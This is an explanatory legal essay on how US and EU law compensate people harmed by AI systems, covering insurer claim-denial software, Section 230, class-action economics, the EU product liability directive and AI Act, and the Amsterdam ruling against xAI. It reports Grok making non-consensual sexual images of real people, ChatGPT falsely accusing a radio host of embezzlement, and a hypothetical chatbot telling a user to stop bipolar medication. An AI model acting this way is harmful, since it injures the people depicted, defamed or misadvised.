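Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco with self-driving Volvos on 14 December 2016. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles. Twenty other companies had one, but Uber had not applied, arguing that its cars weren't legally autonomous because a person behind the wheel had to monitor them. A week later, the state revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. The next day, Uber sent them by truck to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads".

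A permit cost $150, so the fee can't explain the move. Uber may have wanted to avoid reporting crashes and publishing how often a human had to take over, as permit holders had to do. It may also not have wanted to concede that the rules applied to it. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing in San Francisco, but kept a much larger operation in Arizona.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the Arizona cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was in control. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

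Ducey suspended Uber's tests within days, and the company ended its Arizona programme that May. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after her death. A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Arizona charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

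The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major crashes, listed the distracted driver first among the causes. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. That finding supports critics of the move, but it doesn't prove that Herzberg would have lived if Uber had stayed in California. A California permit would have revealed the cars' performance sooner, but it would not have put an inspector in the car to watch the driver. After the crash, the *New York Times* reported that Uber's cars in Arizona had struggled to average 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo, Google's sister company, had reported about 5,600 miles in California, although the two companies drove on different roads.

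Moving to Arizona also didn't free Uber from liability for injuries. Arizona's constitution bars the legislature from limiting damages for injury or death, and its courts normally reduce an award by the victim's share of the blame rather than deny it. However, a jury can deny damages if drugs or alcohol made the victim at least half responsible, and tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood. Because the case settled, no jury considered that defence.

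### Responses that leave no trace

These cases came to light because people noticed that a service or feature was missing, or because a company disclosed its restrictions. For example, a user in Chicago sees an error message and tells a reporter, or a company describes its restrictions to a judge. But a company that applies the strictest state's rule to everyone usually has no reason to announce it, and its customers in other states may never learn why the app has a warning or lacks a feature.

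Some nationwide changes do become public. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would give all its American customers the rights in California's new privacy law, which was good publicity. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved its settlement with Illinois users, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition worldwide and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Meta cited public concern and unclear regulation, so it's impossible to tell how much Illinois influenced the decision. If the state's law was the main cause, it changed the product for far more people than all the withdrawals from Illinois combined.

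Products that companies never launch are even harder to find, because people don't notice the absence of an app that never existed. A start-up may abandon a therapy chatbot after reading the Illinois law, or an investor may refuse to fund it. Either decision might prevent an injury or deprive people of something useful.

Companies also choose which costs to publicise. Ash used its withdrawal to lobby, and xAI described its changes while asking a judge to suspend the law. Both had reason to stress the damage, whereas a company that complied cheaply has little to gain by telling its competitors or legislators. Relying on announced withdrawals would therefore probably overstate how often companies leave strict states and how much the rules cost. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing how the same apps behave in all fifty states. They would need companies' internal records to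 learn about nationwide changes and cancelled products, and those records seldom become public outside lawsuits.

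## Harms that leave the injured person without a remedy

Companies' internal records usually become public only when someone sues, and many people harmed by AI have no claim worth bringing. A federal law may override their rights under state law. A court may not count what happened to them as an injury, or the person responsible may be anonymous, abroad or bankrupt. Some claims would cost more to bring than the person could recover, and others can be brought only by a public official, who may never act. Some of these people would have done better in another state, but others would have lost in any state.

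### Health plans under federal law

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most job-based health plans, but not those of governments and churches. It overrides state laws that "relate to" the plans it governs, except laws that regulate insurance. The exception doesn't cover self-funded plans, in which the employer pays claims from its own funds, because states can't treat those plans as insurers. KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025) found that 67 percent of covered workers were in self-funded plans. Many employers with such plans hire an insurer to process the claims, so a worker with an insurer's card may not know which kind of plan she has.

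ERISA also limits what a patient can win. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed an arthritis drug, Aetna refused to pay for it, and the cheaper drug he took instead put him in the hospital. He sued under a Texas law that required insurers to take ordinary care in coverage decisions. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that ERISA's own remedies displaced that claim. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result but complained of a "regulatory vacuum" in which federal law removes nearly all state remedies and supplies few of its own.

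A patient who wins under ERISA gets the denied benefit and, if the judge agrees, lawyers' fees. Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025), an advocacy piece, describes Frank Wurzbacher, whose new insurer wouldn't fully cover the injections that controlled his prostate cancer but would cover castration. He had the surgery, and the insurer soon reversed its decision. A lawsuit could have won him only the injections, which he no longer needed. Patients can also ask for an independent review when an insurer denies coverage on medical grounds. The review may restore the coverage but doesn't compensate them for the delay.

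The same limits apply when software helps to deny a claim. Six patients sued Cigna in California over PxDx, a process that compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. They alleged that Cigna's doctors used it to reject more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx was not AI or an algorithm, that it reviewed claims only after treatment, and that most patients paid nothing extra when it denied one (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

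In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. He let some of them argue that Cigna had broken its duties under the plans, which promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna could not satisfy that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd also allowed a claim under a California law that reserves these decisions for licensed professionals, because that law regulates insurance, but workers in self-funded plans couldn't use it.

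When Cigna (2025) answered the complaint in May, the claim for unpaid benefits was no longer part of the case. The remaining claims could make Cigna change its process and perhaps give up money it saved.

Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public health programme for older Americans, has its own federal law. Members of UnitedHealth's plans allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to decide how much care they could have after a serious illness, whatever their doctors recommended. UnitedHealth denies doing so. The members say the company reversed more than 90 percent of the denials that were appealed. That figure can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The members also say UnitedHealth sent a new denial after each successful appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the appeals process so that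 none reached a court.

Some of the patients died. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim still dismissed five of the seven state-law claims because the Medicare Act already regulates how insurers decide coverage. The other two, both contract claims, survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. An insurer whose documents didn't mention who decides would probably have had those claims dismissed too.

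The members' lawyers now propose to measure damages partly by the extra premium people paid for a plan worth less than promised, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that bars customers from challenging prices a regulator has approved. The judge has not yet decided whether the members can sue as a class.

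The four patients below could receive the same denial from the same software.

| How the patient is insured | State rules on who may deny a claim | Money beyond the treatment itself |
|---|---|---|
| Buys her own policy | Apply | Often, if the insurer acted in bad faith |
| Employer buys the insurance | Apply, on Drozd's reasoning | Generally no |
| Employer pays claims itself | Don't apply | Generally no |
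| Medicare Advantage | Mostly don't apply | Only for a broken contract, on Tunheim's reasoning |

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects an online service from liability only for information that someone else provides. A company responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content has no protection. Courts are still deciding how this rule applies to generative AI.

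On the same day in March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in two lawsuits against Meta over scam advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had lured them into a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. Seeborg held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta, because the text was Meta's creation even if scammers had supplied the idea. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to promote investments, and the plaintiffs objected that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had written the lies.

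The Bouck investors still lost. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that the argument that had defeated Section 230 also led to the dismissal of their case. If Meta helped write the false statements, the suit was about false statements that led people to buy securities, and a 1998 federal law bars state-law class actions of that kind. Seeborg dismissed the case in June, and another judge followed him in two similar cases in July. The investors could try a federal securities claim, but Goldman doubts they would succeed.

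Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that Seeborg was wrong about Section 230. They say an AI tool should count as neutral because it works the same way whether or not its user is a criminal. That argument fits an advertising tool better than a chatbot, because a scammer tells the tool what to promise, while someone who asks a chatbot a medical question doesn't supply the answer. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it doesn't protect chatbots. Section 230 more plausibly protects a program that repeats a website's words exactly.

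Whether Section 230 protects generative AI companies is unsettled, but the trend favours plaintiffs. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case. According to Fortune (2025), Senator Ted Cruz blocked a Senate bill that would have denied AI companies this protection.

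### Injuries that courts don't count

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and didn't believe it, and Walters conceded that he had lost nothing. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly for those reasons.

A harmful error is harder to challenge when the person it affects never sees it. Under *TransUnion*, a federal court will usually not award damages for a false record that never left the company's files. Software that scores tenants or job applicants can leave similar errors in its records, and the people it scores may not know they have a score.

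Three of the six Cigna patients lost two of their claims because they couldn't show that the PxDx software had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial came with a particular letter and that these patients had not received one. The patients suspected that Cigna was hiding its use of PxDx but had no evidence, and Drozd accepted Cigna's account. That account may well have been right, but only Cigna's records could have shown otherwise, and the patients lost those claims before they could demand the records.

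Another of the six, Randall Rentsch, said he learned about PxDx from a news article in 2023. But a 2016 letter had mentioned it, and his plan allowed only three years to sue over unpaid benefits, so Drozd held that he was too late for that claim.

Small disadvantages spread over many people are hard to prove even with full records. Suppose 10,000 people with gaps in their work history apply for jobs through the same screening software. A fair program would give 1,000 of them an interview, but this one penalizes gaps and selects only 800, so 200 people miss out on an interview. Each of the 9,200 rejected applicants has only about a 2 percent chance of being one of the 200, and a civil court normally requires proof that harm was more likely than not.

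Discrimination law can solve this problem for age or race by letting a group prove its case with statistics, as the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* hope to do. A gap in work history isn't a protected characteristic, so applicants rejected for one would have to show that the program in effect disadvantaged a protected group, such as women.

### Wrongdoers who can't be found or can't pay

More than half of the victims of fake sexual images don't know who made them, according to testimony that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited in its defence of the state's nudification ban. One woman, Mallory Jones, didn't find out for over seven months that a man had posted AI-made pictures of her on several pornographic sites. A victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to order websites to identify him, but that takes a lawyer, money and records that the websites may not have kept.

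The operators of these tools can be just as hard to reach. San Francisco's city attorney sued the people behind 16 nudification websites in 2024. Some defendants were in Estonia and Britain, and the city could not name others. An American victim who won a judgment against a foreign operator would need a foreign court to enforce it, just as Europe's regulators would need American help to collect from Clearview. The scammers in the Meta cases were allegedly in China, which is one reason their victims sued Meta.

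Minnesota's ban lets victims sue the company that runs the tool even if they never find the person who used it. This is useful against a company with money, but much less so against an anonymous website. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits, including those over Grok's images.

Even when an injured person can identify the start-up responsible, it may have no money left to pay them. Embodied, which sold an $800 AI companion robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. The robot depended on the company's servers, and Embodied warned that it might not be able to give refunds. When a company goes bankrupt, lenders with a claim on its assets are paid first, and customers and accident victims usually share what remains with the other creditors. Insurance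 can cover some of these losses, but since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

### Claims that cost more than they can win

Most injured people pay their lawyer a share of whatever the lawyer wins for them. A lawyer who works this way will take a case only if

chance of winning × lawyer's share × award > cost of the case.

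The figures below are invented, except for each chatbot customer's $30,000 hospital bill and the 100,000 people an app wrongly charged $20 each. Costs include the lawyer's time.

| Claim | Award | Chance of winning | Lawyer's share | Expected fee | Cost | Worth bringing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's hospital bill | $30,000 | 40% | One third | $4,000 | $60,000 | No |
| A child's death | $3 million | 40% | One third | $400,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
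| One person's statutory damages | $5,000 | 50% | One third | $833 | $20,000 | No |
| Class of 100,000, $20 each | $2 million | 30% | 25% | $150,000 | $1 million | No |
| Same class, $1,000 each in statutory damages | $100 million | 30% | 25% | $7.5 million | $1 million | Yes |

A class action over claims of $20 each would need about 667,000 members before a lawyer could expect to break even. Statutory damages make one person's claim worth bringing only if the law also makes the losing company pay the winner's lawyer. If a judge would award $45,000 in fees for work that cost the lawyer $20,000, an even chance of winning is worth $22,500, and the $5,000 claim becomes worth bringing. Fee awards can be far larger than the damages. LexBlog (2026) reports an ERISA case over an employee share plan that ended with $11,029.50 in damages and $2.36 million in lawyers' fees.

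A case about an insurer's software may cost more than $1 million. By August 2026, three years after the Cigna suit began, the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed a schedule for arguing over class status into March 2027, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Such a case may also fail. In March 2026 a Minnesota judge refused to let patients sue as a class over HIV-prevention coverage because their expert had no reliable way to identify class members from claims data, Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports.

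State law changes every number in this calculation. A cap on damages reduces the award, a strict rule on shared blame reduces the chance of winning, and a rule requiring more expert evidence raises the cost. A class waiver in the terms of service limits each customer to the first or third row of the table. ERISA similarly limits the award to the benefit, so even a certain win over a $2,000 scan would earn the lawyer only $667 unless the judge added fees.

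Some of these cases arguably shouldn't be brought, because spending $60,000 to move $30,000 from a company to a customer is wasteful. A refund scheme or a small-claims court could handle many disputes more cheaply. But if no one sues, the company has less reason to fix the product, and the same mistake may hurt thousands of others.

### When only the attorney general can act

An attorney general doesn't need a share of the award, so a small claim can still be worth bringing, but staff and priorities limit which claims the office pursues. Only Oregon's attorney general can enforce the state's general privacy act. In the act's first six months, from July 2024, the office received 110 complaints and opened 21 matters. Those complaints covered all kinds of privacy issues, and few offices publish separate figures for AI.

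Colorado's budget for its new law on automated decisions adds 0.4 of an employee, or roughly 800 hours a year. If investigating a complaint properly takes 40 hours, that is enough for 20 complaints a year in a state of about six million people. The enforcing office can move other staff to a big case, and one well-chosen case may change how a whole industry behaves. But an applicant with an ordinary complaint has little chance of having it investigated.

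The people affected may receive nothing even when a case succeeds. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for at least four Texas hospitals. The state alleged that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy. Pieces denied wrongdoing, agreed to disclose more about its products and paid no penalty. Patients received nothing, and the settlement didn't establish whether inaccurate summaries had harmed any of them.

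### Which gaps come from differences between states

| Why the person gets nothing | Could another state's law have helped? | What a national AI law would need |
|---|---|---|
| ERISA or the Medicare Act | Rarely | Changes to those acts |
| Section 230 or federal securities law | No | Changes to those laws |
| An error that nobody saw | Sometimes, in state court | A right to be told, and a court that can hear the claim |
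| An unknown or foreign wrongdoer | Sometimes, if the toolmaker is liable | Liability for toolmakers |
| An insolvent company | Rarely | Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund |
| A claim that is too small | Often | Statutory damages or lawyers' fees |
| Only an official can sue | Often | A private right of action |

States themselves create the gaps in the last two rows. An Illinois resident whose faceprint is stolen can sue, but a Texas resident cannot, because their legislatures made different choices. A single national law would remove that difference, either by giving Texans the right to sue or by taking it away from Illinoisans.

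The first two rows show that uniform law can create a gap. ERISA gives large employers one set of rules, as Congress intended, and gives patients in every state the same narrow remedy. Its defenders make a serious argument that if patients could win large damages, premiums might rise and some employers might stop offering coverage. The burden of the narrow remedy falls on the few patients whom a wrong denial injures badly.

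### How much ordinary tort law already covers

One response is that courts don't need new AI laws, because negligence and product liability already apply to new products. The lawsuits against OpenAI support that view, since none of the families needed an AI statute to file, and one written in 2020 would probably not have anticipated their claims. These cases concern deaths and serious injuries, the company is easy to find and can pay, and the possible awards are large enough to attract lawyers.

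Tort law covers much less when the harm isn't physical. In most states a person generally can't recover in negligence for a purely financial loss unless the company owed them a special duty. A rejected tenant, an underpaid gig worker or someone whose benefits stopped because of a software error would usually need to sue under a contract or a statute. Federal law can also override state tort claims, as it did in *Davila*.

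The strength of the argument therefore depends on which harms are most common. If AI mostly causes occasional severe injuries, ordinary tort law can deal with many of them, though unevenly from state to state. But if it mostly causes many small losses and hidden errors, as automated scoring and claims processing can, few of the people affected will have a tort claim that a lawyer would take.

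## How the European Union handles the same problem

Suppose the chatbot company has a fifth customer, who lives in Utrecht in the Netherlands. She pays €20 a month, chats with the app in Dutch, and stops taking her bipolar medicine because the app tells her to. Her compulsory health insurance covers her hospital bill apart from a €385 excess, so her own loss is mostly lost wages and suffering, say €10,000. She tapped "I agree" on terms that send every dispute to Texas and cap the company's liability at $100.

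The European Union (EU) settles some of her questions through regulations, which apply directly in its 27 member states, and others through directives, which each state must pass its own laws to implement. Regulations determine where she can sue and which country's law governs her claim, and a directive covers defective products. Dutch law determines most of the rest, including how much compensation she can receive for her suffering.

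### A home court that the terms can't take away

The EU's regulation on jurisdiction, known as Brussels I recast, lets a consumer sue a business in her home courts if the business directs its activities to her country, even if it is based outside the EU. The business can sue her only there. An American company's forum selection clause can't change this unless she agrees to it after the dispute has begun or it only gives her more courts to choose from. The Texas clause that moved Ashley St. Clair's case would not move the EU consumer's case, and the court would not need to examine the design of the sign-up page, such as the colour of its links.

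In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a company does not direct business to a country merely because people there can open its website. It told judges to look for signs such as a foreign language or currency and paid advertising aimed at the country. A company that sells subscriptions in Dutch and charges in euros would very likely be directing business to the Netherlands.

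These consumer rules cover contract disputes, but she is claiming for an injury. In *Reliantco* (2020), the Court of Justice extended them to injury claims that are inseparable from a contract, and hers probably qualifies. People who never signed up can sue in the place where the harm happened if the company is based in another member state. If the company is American, each member state applies its own jurisdiction rules.

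The company would also struggle to force her into arbitration. Under a 1993 directive, unfair standard terms don't bind consumers. The directive lists some compulsory arbitration clauses and limits on liability for death or injury as potentially unfair. Judges must check for unfair terms even if the consumer never raises the point. That rule would have helped the Californian whose case went to Texas because he filed no response.

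Collecting the damages could be harder than winning them. A Dutch judgment is enforceable in Ireland almost automatically, but if the company has no assets in Europe, she needs a California court to enforce it. California's statute on foreign judgments covers damages but not fines, so she is better placed than the regulators that fined Clearview. However, the same statute lets a judge refuse to recognize a judgment if the parties had agreed to settle their dispute elsewhere, so the Texas clause might still stop her from collecting.

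### One set of choice-of-law rules

Two more regulations determine which country's law applies, Rome I for contracts and Rome II for most injuries. Under Rome I the company can choose Californian law for its contract, but she keeps any protection that Dutch law doesn't let consumers give up. In a 2016 case about Amazon's terms, the Court of Justice also held that a clause choosing Luxembourg law was unfair if it gave customers the impression that no other law protected them.

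Rome II generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. For defective products, it first applies the law of the victim's home country, if the product was on sale there. A company can't use its standard terms to choose a different law for a consumer's future injuries.

The Georgian who breathed the fumes could win $500,000 or nothing depending on where she filed, but the customer in Utrecht would get Dutch law in a Dutch, Irish or German court. Dutch law reduces an award by the victim's share of the blame, so if a judge found her 60 percent responsible, she would still receive about €4,000, subject to an adjustment for fairness. However, Denmark doesn't take part in either Rome regulation, and Rome II leaves out defamation and privacy claims, so national choice-of-law rules still govern those claims.

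### A product law that covers software

Since 1985, a European directive has made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it left open whether software was a product. Its replacement, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), covers stand-alone software, software delivered as a service and AI systems (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Chatbots already on sale by then stay under the old rules, at least until a substantial modification makes them new products.

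Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to Florida's consumer-expectation test, and it does not require a claimant to show that the chatbot could have been designed more safely, as Texas law does. She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways.

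If her transcript and hospital records convince the judge that her claim is plausible, the judge must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of how the app answers medical questions, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the judge presumes that the app was defective. The same presumption applies if she shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned. Once she has established a defect, the judge presumes that it caused any injury typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

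An American plaintiff would find some of this familiar, since US courts already order disclosure and decide civil cases on what is more likely than not. The change is larger in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be close to certain. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the disclosure duty goes beyond the country's existing court procedure, according to Reed Smith.

The company's best defence may be that bad advice isn't a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also excludes information. The customer in Utrecht would answer that the app composed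 the advice itself and lacked a filter for questions about prescriptions. This is much the same argument that a plaintiff could make under Judge Conway's order in *Garcia*, and a European court could accept or reject it.

If she wins, the company can't rely on its $100 cap, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit this liability. She could also sue the developer that licensed the model, as the maker of a defective component.

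#### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith counted three that had finished by about August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts. Of these, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and aimed to adopt theirs in the autumn. Another seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but had not published a draft. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

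If a country misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law, its residents are worse off, because a person can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The injured person could also try to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline.

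Countries that adopt the directive on time can still differ on some points. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. An AI company might well raise this defence over a reply that no test had produced, but Finland will continue to rule it out. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a lower threshold for the presumption in complex cases, which may conflict with the directive.

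### The fault rules that the EU abandoned

The new product law covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, and it doesn't apply to a hospital or employer that uses a sound product carelessly. In September 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward a second directive for claims based on fault.

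That proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have required fault for liability. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, and that the breach had probably affected what the AI system did, the judge would have presumed that the breach caused the system's behavior. Judges could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Business groups had called the directive unnecessary alongside the new product law. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the text, objected to the withdrawal.

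Voss had a point for people like the job applicants whom software rejected for gaps in their work history, since they have no injury that the product law recognises. They depend on national fault law, which varies a good deal. French law lets people claim for almost any loss caused by someone's fault, including a lost chance, which judges value in proportion to how likely it was to succeed. German law generally refuses negligence claims for purely financial losses unless there is a contract or a special statute. So for the small and hidden harms that tort law handles worst, remedies in the EU vary by country, much as they vary by state in the US.

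### Privacy claims and group lawsuits

Residents of every member state can sue for damages under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, whereas most Americans can't sue under their state privacy acts. The GDPR sets no fixed sum per violation, so a European has to prove some damage. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a man who sued the Austrian postal company because its algorithm had guessed which political party he would favour. The court held that a breach alone doesn't entitle a person to compensation, but that the resulting harm doesn't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be right for a Facebook user who had lost control of scraped data. An Illinois user got about four times that from Facebook without proving a loss.

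The GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation when software rejects them, at least where the decision was automated. An Austrian woman was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know how the system had actually used her data. Under an earlier ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The GDPR right is narrower than Colorado's new act, which covers software that materially influences a human's decision, but individuals can sue to enforce it.

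Claims of €100 are practical only when many people sue together. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tried to bring other Facebook users' claims along with his own in Vienna, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a consumer's right to sue in their home court covered only his own claims. Since June 2023, a directive has required every EU country to let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue for compensation on behalf of many people. Each country decides whether its residents must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but consumers living in other countries must always opt in.

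### Why so many complaints end up in Ireland

Public enforcement of the GDPR depends on where a company has its main EU establishment. That country's data protection authority leads cross-border investigations. The other authorities can object to its draft decision, and a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so regulators in several countries pursued Clearview separately. OpenAI also had no lead authority in March 2023, when Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy for about four weeks. In 2024 it made its Dublin company responsible for European users' data.

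Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and X run their European services from Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for most of the largest companies. Critics say it is slow and too lenient with firms that matter to the country's economy. The best evidence of leniency comes from cases in which the European Data Protection Board intervened. In 2020 the commission proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but after the board intervened the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. In 2022 the commission proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the board's decision led to a fine of €1.2 billion the next year. Ireland's defenders can reply that these are among the largest privacy fines anywhere, and that the system worked as designed because other countries could correct Ireland's proposals.

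Much of the Irish regulator's work on AI happens before any fine. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of what it calls supervision, in which staff question companies about planned products and recommend changes. Supervision can delay a launch, as it did for Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini. Google opened Bard in 180 countries on 10 May 2023, but not in the EU. It planned to add the EU in June, but the Irish regulator said it had not yet received the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, after Google agreed to explain more to users and give them more control over their data.

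Europeans got Bard two months later than Americans, with better privacy notices, and the delay was the only known drawback. A company that would abandon a state that provides 2 percent of its profit has much more reason to adapt its product for a market of 450 million people. One regulator's questions also delayed the launch in all 27 EU countries, and no American state could delay a launch nationwide.

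### The AI Act after the 2026 delays

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's main law on the safety of AI systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of its most demanding parts, because technical standards weren't ready and several countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways |
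| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and deepfakes need labels |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027, originally August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education |
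| 2 August 2028, originally August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

A high-risk system already on sale when the EU's rules for it take effect is exempt from them until someone significantly changes its design. An employer in Cologne could buy screening software in November 2027 and use the same version for years without taking on the new duties, though the GDPR and discrimination law would still apply. Colorado borrowed the high-risk idea for its first AI act. The replacement act takes effect eleven months before the EU's rules for hiring software.

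The delay also affects lawsuits. Under the new product law, a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective, but plaintiffs can't rely on that presumption until the rule applies. The delay makes little difference to the customer in Utrecht, because a companion chatbot generally isn't high-risk. The company has to tell her that she is talking to a machine, as in California, but the AI Act gives her no claim for money if it doesn't.

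The Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and any AI built into the largest online platforms. Her chatbot runs on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it. Both levels began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission. Fines for the banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU budget. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring group actions over breaches of the Act.

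### Grok in Europe

European authorities responded under several laws at once to the sexualised images that X users made with Grok in late December 2025 and early January 2026. The fastest result came from a lawsuit by Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse. It applied to a court in Amsterdam on 19 February for an urgent order against xAI and X's American and Irish companies, and won 35 days later.

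The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) based jurisdiction on three sets of rules. The judge relied on the GDPR for the claims against xAI and the Irish company about undressing real people, since both companies had described themselves as responsible for Dutch users' data. For images of invented children, which may involve nobody's data, she used Brussels I recast against the Irish company, because the harm occurred in the Netherlands. She used Dutch procedural law for the remaining claims against the American companies because the claims were so closely connected. The terms of service did not affect jurisdiction because Offlimits was suing to protect victims and hadn't accepted any.

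The companies' lawyers categorically denied on 6 March that Grok could still make such images of real people. Three days later, Offlimits used it to turn a photograph of a man into a video of him undressing, without any check that he had consented. The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do, so the court could order the company to stop whether or not it was liable for the pictures.

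She prohibited xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok is in breach of the ban. Each of the three companies must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day it violates the order, up to €10 million.

xAI's changes for Minnesota applied only to users there, but the Amsterdam order protects the person in the picture, wherever the user is. Offlimits (2026) argues that this amounts to a worldwide ban, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live. That is the winner's reading, and nobody can be sure that an American court would help to enforce it. X's Irish company is an easier target. The order brought no money to the people in the pictures, since Offlimits hadn't asked for damages.

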